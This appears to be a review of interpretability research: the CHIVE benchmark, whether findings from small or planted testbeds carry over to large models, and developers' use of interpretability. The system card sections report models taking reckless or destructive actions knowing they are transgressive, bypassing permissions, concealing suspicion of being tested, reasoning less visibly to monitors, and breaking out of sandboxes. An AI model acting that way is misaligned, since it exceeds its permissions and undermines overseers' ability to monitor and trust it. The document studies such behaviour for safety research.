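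The best achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Some evidence suggests that Opus had not reached the limit by reading conversations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour. On the full set of claims from new investigations, the trained model scored 0.015 higher than Opus, and a much larger Qwen model trained the same way scored 0.033 higher. The improvement need not come from the models' internals, because Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did.

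CHIVE also covers only behaviour that a simple edit can switch on or off. One of the paper's authors argues, in a note published with the accompanying post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that interpretability is most likely to help where such edits are hard to make. For example, a model might refrain from causing serious harm because it suspects a test, without mentioning the suspicion. A more realistic test could check this, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. The author still considers the paper's result evidence against the tools, because they could plausibly have helped. One model nearly always chose the television show listed first and, in its written reasoning, attributed the choice to the show's fame. After the show moved to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses,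 down from all 30. A tool could have revealed that the model was paying attention to the show's position.

Another defence of the tools is that they suggest explanations, which analysts can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They gave two Claude models, trained before those cases appeared, only a description of each behaviour, without its cause. For every behaviour, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But there were only four cases, and people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have hinted at them.

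### Findings from small models that reappeared in larger ones

CHIVE tests whether tools help an analyst. Researchers have had more success in carrying over specific findings about how networks represent things.

Arithmetic is probably the best example. Small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles and add the angles. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models store numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them in much the same way. They tested this account with interventions. A hypothesis from the small networks therefore also fitted models trained on ordinary text, not specifically on modular addition. The helix account may also explain why no method found a variable for carrying the one in Gemma-2 2B, although the two studies used different models.

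Belief states are a second example. Their geometry appeared in a small transformer and in much larger open language models, though the larger models were still given artificial strings.

The evidence for superposition is less direct, because nobody knows a language model's true features. The best support comes from the method by Vafaii and colleagues, which was designed for overlapping directions and beat the other designs on both synthetic data and Gemma-2-2B.

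Some tools also carry over from one trained model to another. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) uses a linear map to transfer tools between models, such as a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. The map is fitted to the two models' activations on paired inputs, with no labels for the second model. Control versions recovered at most 1% of the second model's own refusal effect, so an arbitrary map would not have worked. Transferred tools for detecting sentiment and correct answers did better than anything the researchers could build from the second model's unlabelled activations. Analysts might use such a map to carry a tool from a testbed to a model without known answers, but the study does not test this, and it is still unclear when transfer fails.

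### Does failing an easy test predict failing a hard one?

InterpBench argues that a tool that fails on small planted networks is unlikely to work on real models, and SynthSAEBench argues the same about synthetic vectors. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar argument about CHIVE, whose behaviours have simple causes that anyone can check.

The argument holds only if nearly every tool that works on natural behaviour would pass the planted test. Suppose 30% of tools work on natural behaviour. The table shows what we could infer about a tool from its result on the planted test under three assumptions.

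| Planted test | Working tools that pass | Other tools that pass | Chance the tool works if it fails | Chance the tool works if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 95% | 50% | 4% | 45% |
| Very easy, because training left a trace | 95% | 80% | 10% | 34% |
| Distorted by the planting | 60% | 50% | 26% | 34% |

In the first two rows, failure is strong evidence against a tool. In the second row, a pass is only weak evidence for a tool, because most useless tools pass too. In the third row, neither result changes the initial 30% much. The argument therefore holds when the test is easy, but not when planting has distorted it.

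Some testbeds show signs of distortion. For example, InterpBench's networks have very small gradients, and one method did worse than chance on one planted circuit but best on GPT-2 Small.

Planted structure is also not always easier to read than natural structure. Narrow training leaves traces that can make it easier to find, and the Model Organism Lottery found that habits instilled through more realistic training were often harder to detect. But the logit lens worked better on models that training had damaged less. For example, Wang and colleagues compared two models trained to recommend low doses for Asian patients, which chose the same biased answer to the same question. On the model with better medical knowledge, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "minimal" and "minimizing" alongside the patient's ethnicity. On the other, it showed only the ethnicity, so an analyst would miss the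 link between the patient and the dose. Among the gender-bias models, however, the lens revealed less on those that were better at conversation.

All these studies compare planted models with one another. CHIVE examines natural behaviour but has no planted counterpart, so the difference between its results and AuditBench's could come from the models, the analysts or the kind of question. A more direct test would be to train Gemma to respond to a chosen feature of the prompt, then ask the same predictor the same kind of question about planted and natural causes. If the tools helped only with planted causes, planting would be the likely reason.

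### Small systems as instruments

Small systems can show how an analysis goes wrong, even if scores on them don't predict scores on large ones. Researchers can train forty copies of a bracket network to see how much their attention patterns vary, or try every input to a small rule, but they can't do either with a frontier model. The usual comparison is with medicine, where a drug that cures mice may fail in people, but experiments on mice still reveal how a disease works.

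Many lessons from these testbeds do not depend on model size. For example, an analyst who has seen a probe succeed on random weights can also probe an untrained copy of a large model as a control, and one who has seen two algorithms produce the same circles can test a rival formula.

As critics point out, some mechanisms appear only in large models, so they cannot be found by studying small ones. Researchers can still use small models to form hypotheses to test at scale, as with arithmetic, but not to estimate how often a tool will be right about a model like Claude.

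### How frontier developers use interpretability

Developers already apply these tools to their strongest models and report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic said in the Claude Opus 4.6 card that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that work, the features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find which features influenced the model's behaviour.

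Anthropic made a firmer claim in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. The card also reports that the model often suspected it was being tested but did not always say so.

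When a system card reports what a tool found in a frontier model, nobody can check the finding against a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, note that system cards present most of these findings with caveats, but that many still imply a causal claim. If a card reports that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, readers will be reassured only if they think the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. Most case studies in system cards also lack a baseline that reads only the transcript, so readers cannot tell how much the tool added. The team's post concludes that people should treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence.

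Anthropic has nonetheless come to rely more on interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work and now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

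CHIVE's result could be less relevant to future models if they write down less of their thinking. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, the baseline that read the transcript scored 0.87, probably because the visible reasoning helped it. With less visible reasoning, that baseline may get weaker and leave more room for tools to help. However, the tools didn't improve on the baseline even on the claims where it was unsure.

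Interpretability is also only part of the evidence that developers use. Anthropic, for example, draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

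### The gap between testbeds and frontier models

| Study | Parameters of the model studied |
|---|---|
| Mohammadpour and Franke's hidden common causes | 4,051 |
| Vafa and colleagues' orbits | 109 million |
| Pando | more than 2 billion |
| CHIVE's comparison of tools | 8 billion and 27 billion |
| AuditBench | 70 billion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not disclosed |

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the last gap. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data of Mythos 5 among the details the company has not disclosed.

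In CHIVE's main runs, the models answered without reasoning first and stopped after 500 tokens, while the incidents described in system cards can involve long sequences of actions with real software. CHIVE's screen also keeps only behaviour that appears in at least 30% of responses, and a dangerous action may be much rarer. Test items were harder to find for more capable models because those models showed fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. From the same 4,714 prompts, Karvonen and colleagues obtained 1,497 usable claims about Qwen3-8B but only 1,076 about a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. They used the larger model to study self-prediction but did not test the interpretability tools on it.

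White-box tools require the weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for their frontier models. Outside researchers can run the CHIVE comparison on open models, but only the developer, or an evaluator given access, can run it on a model like Mythos 5.2.
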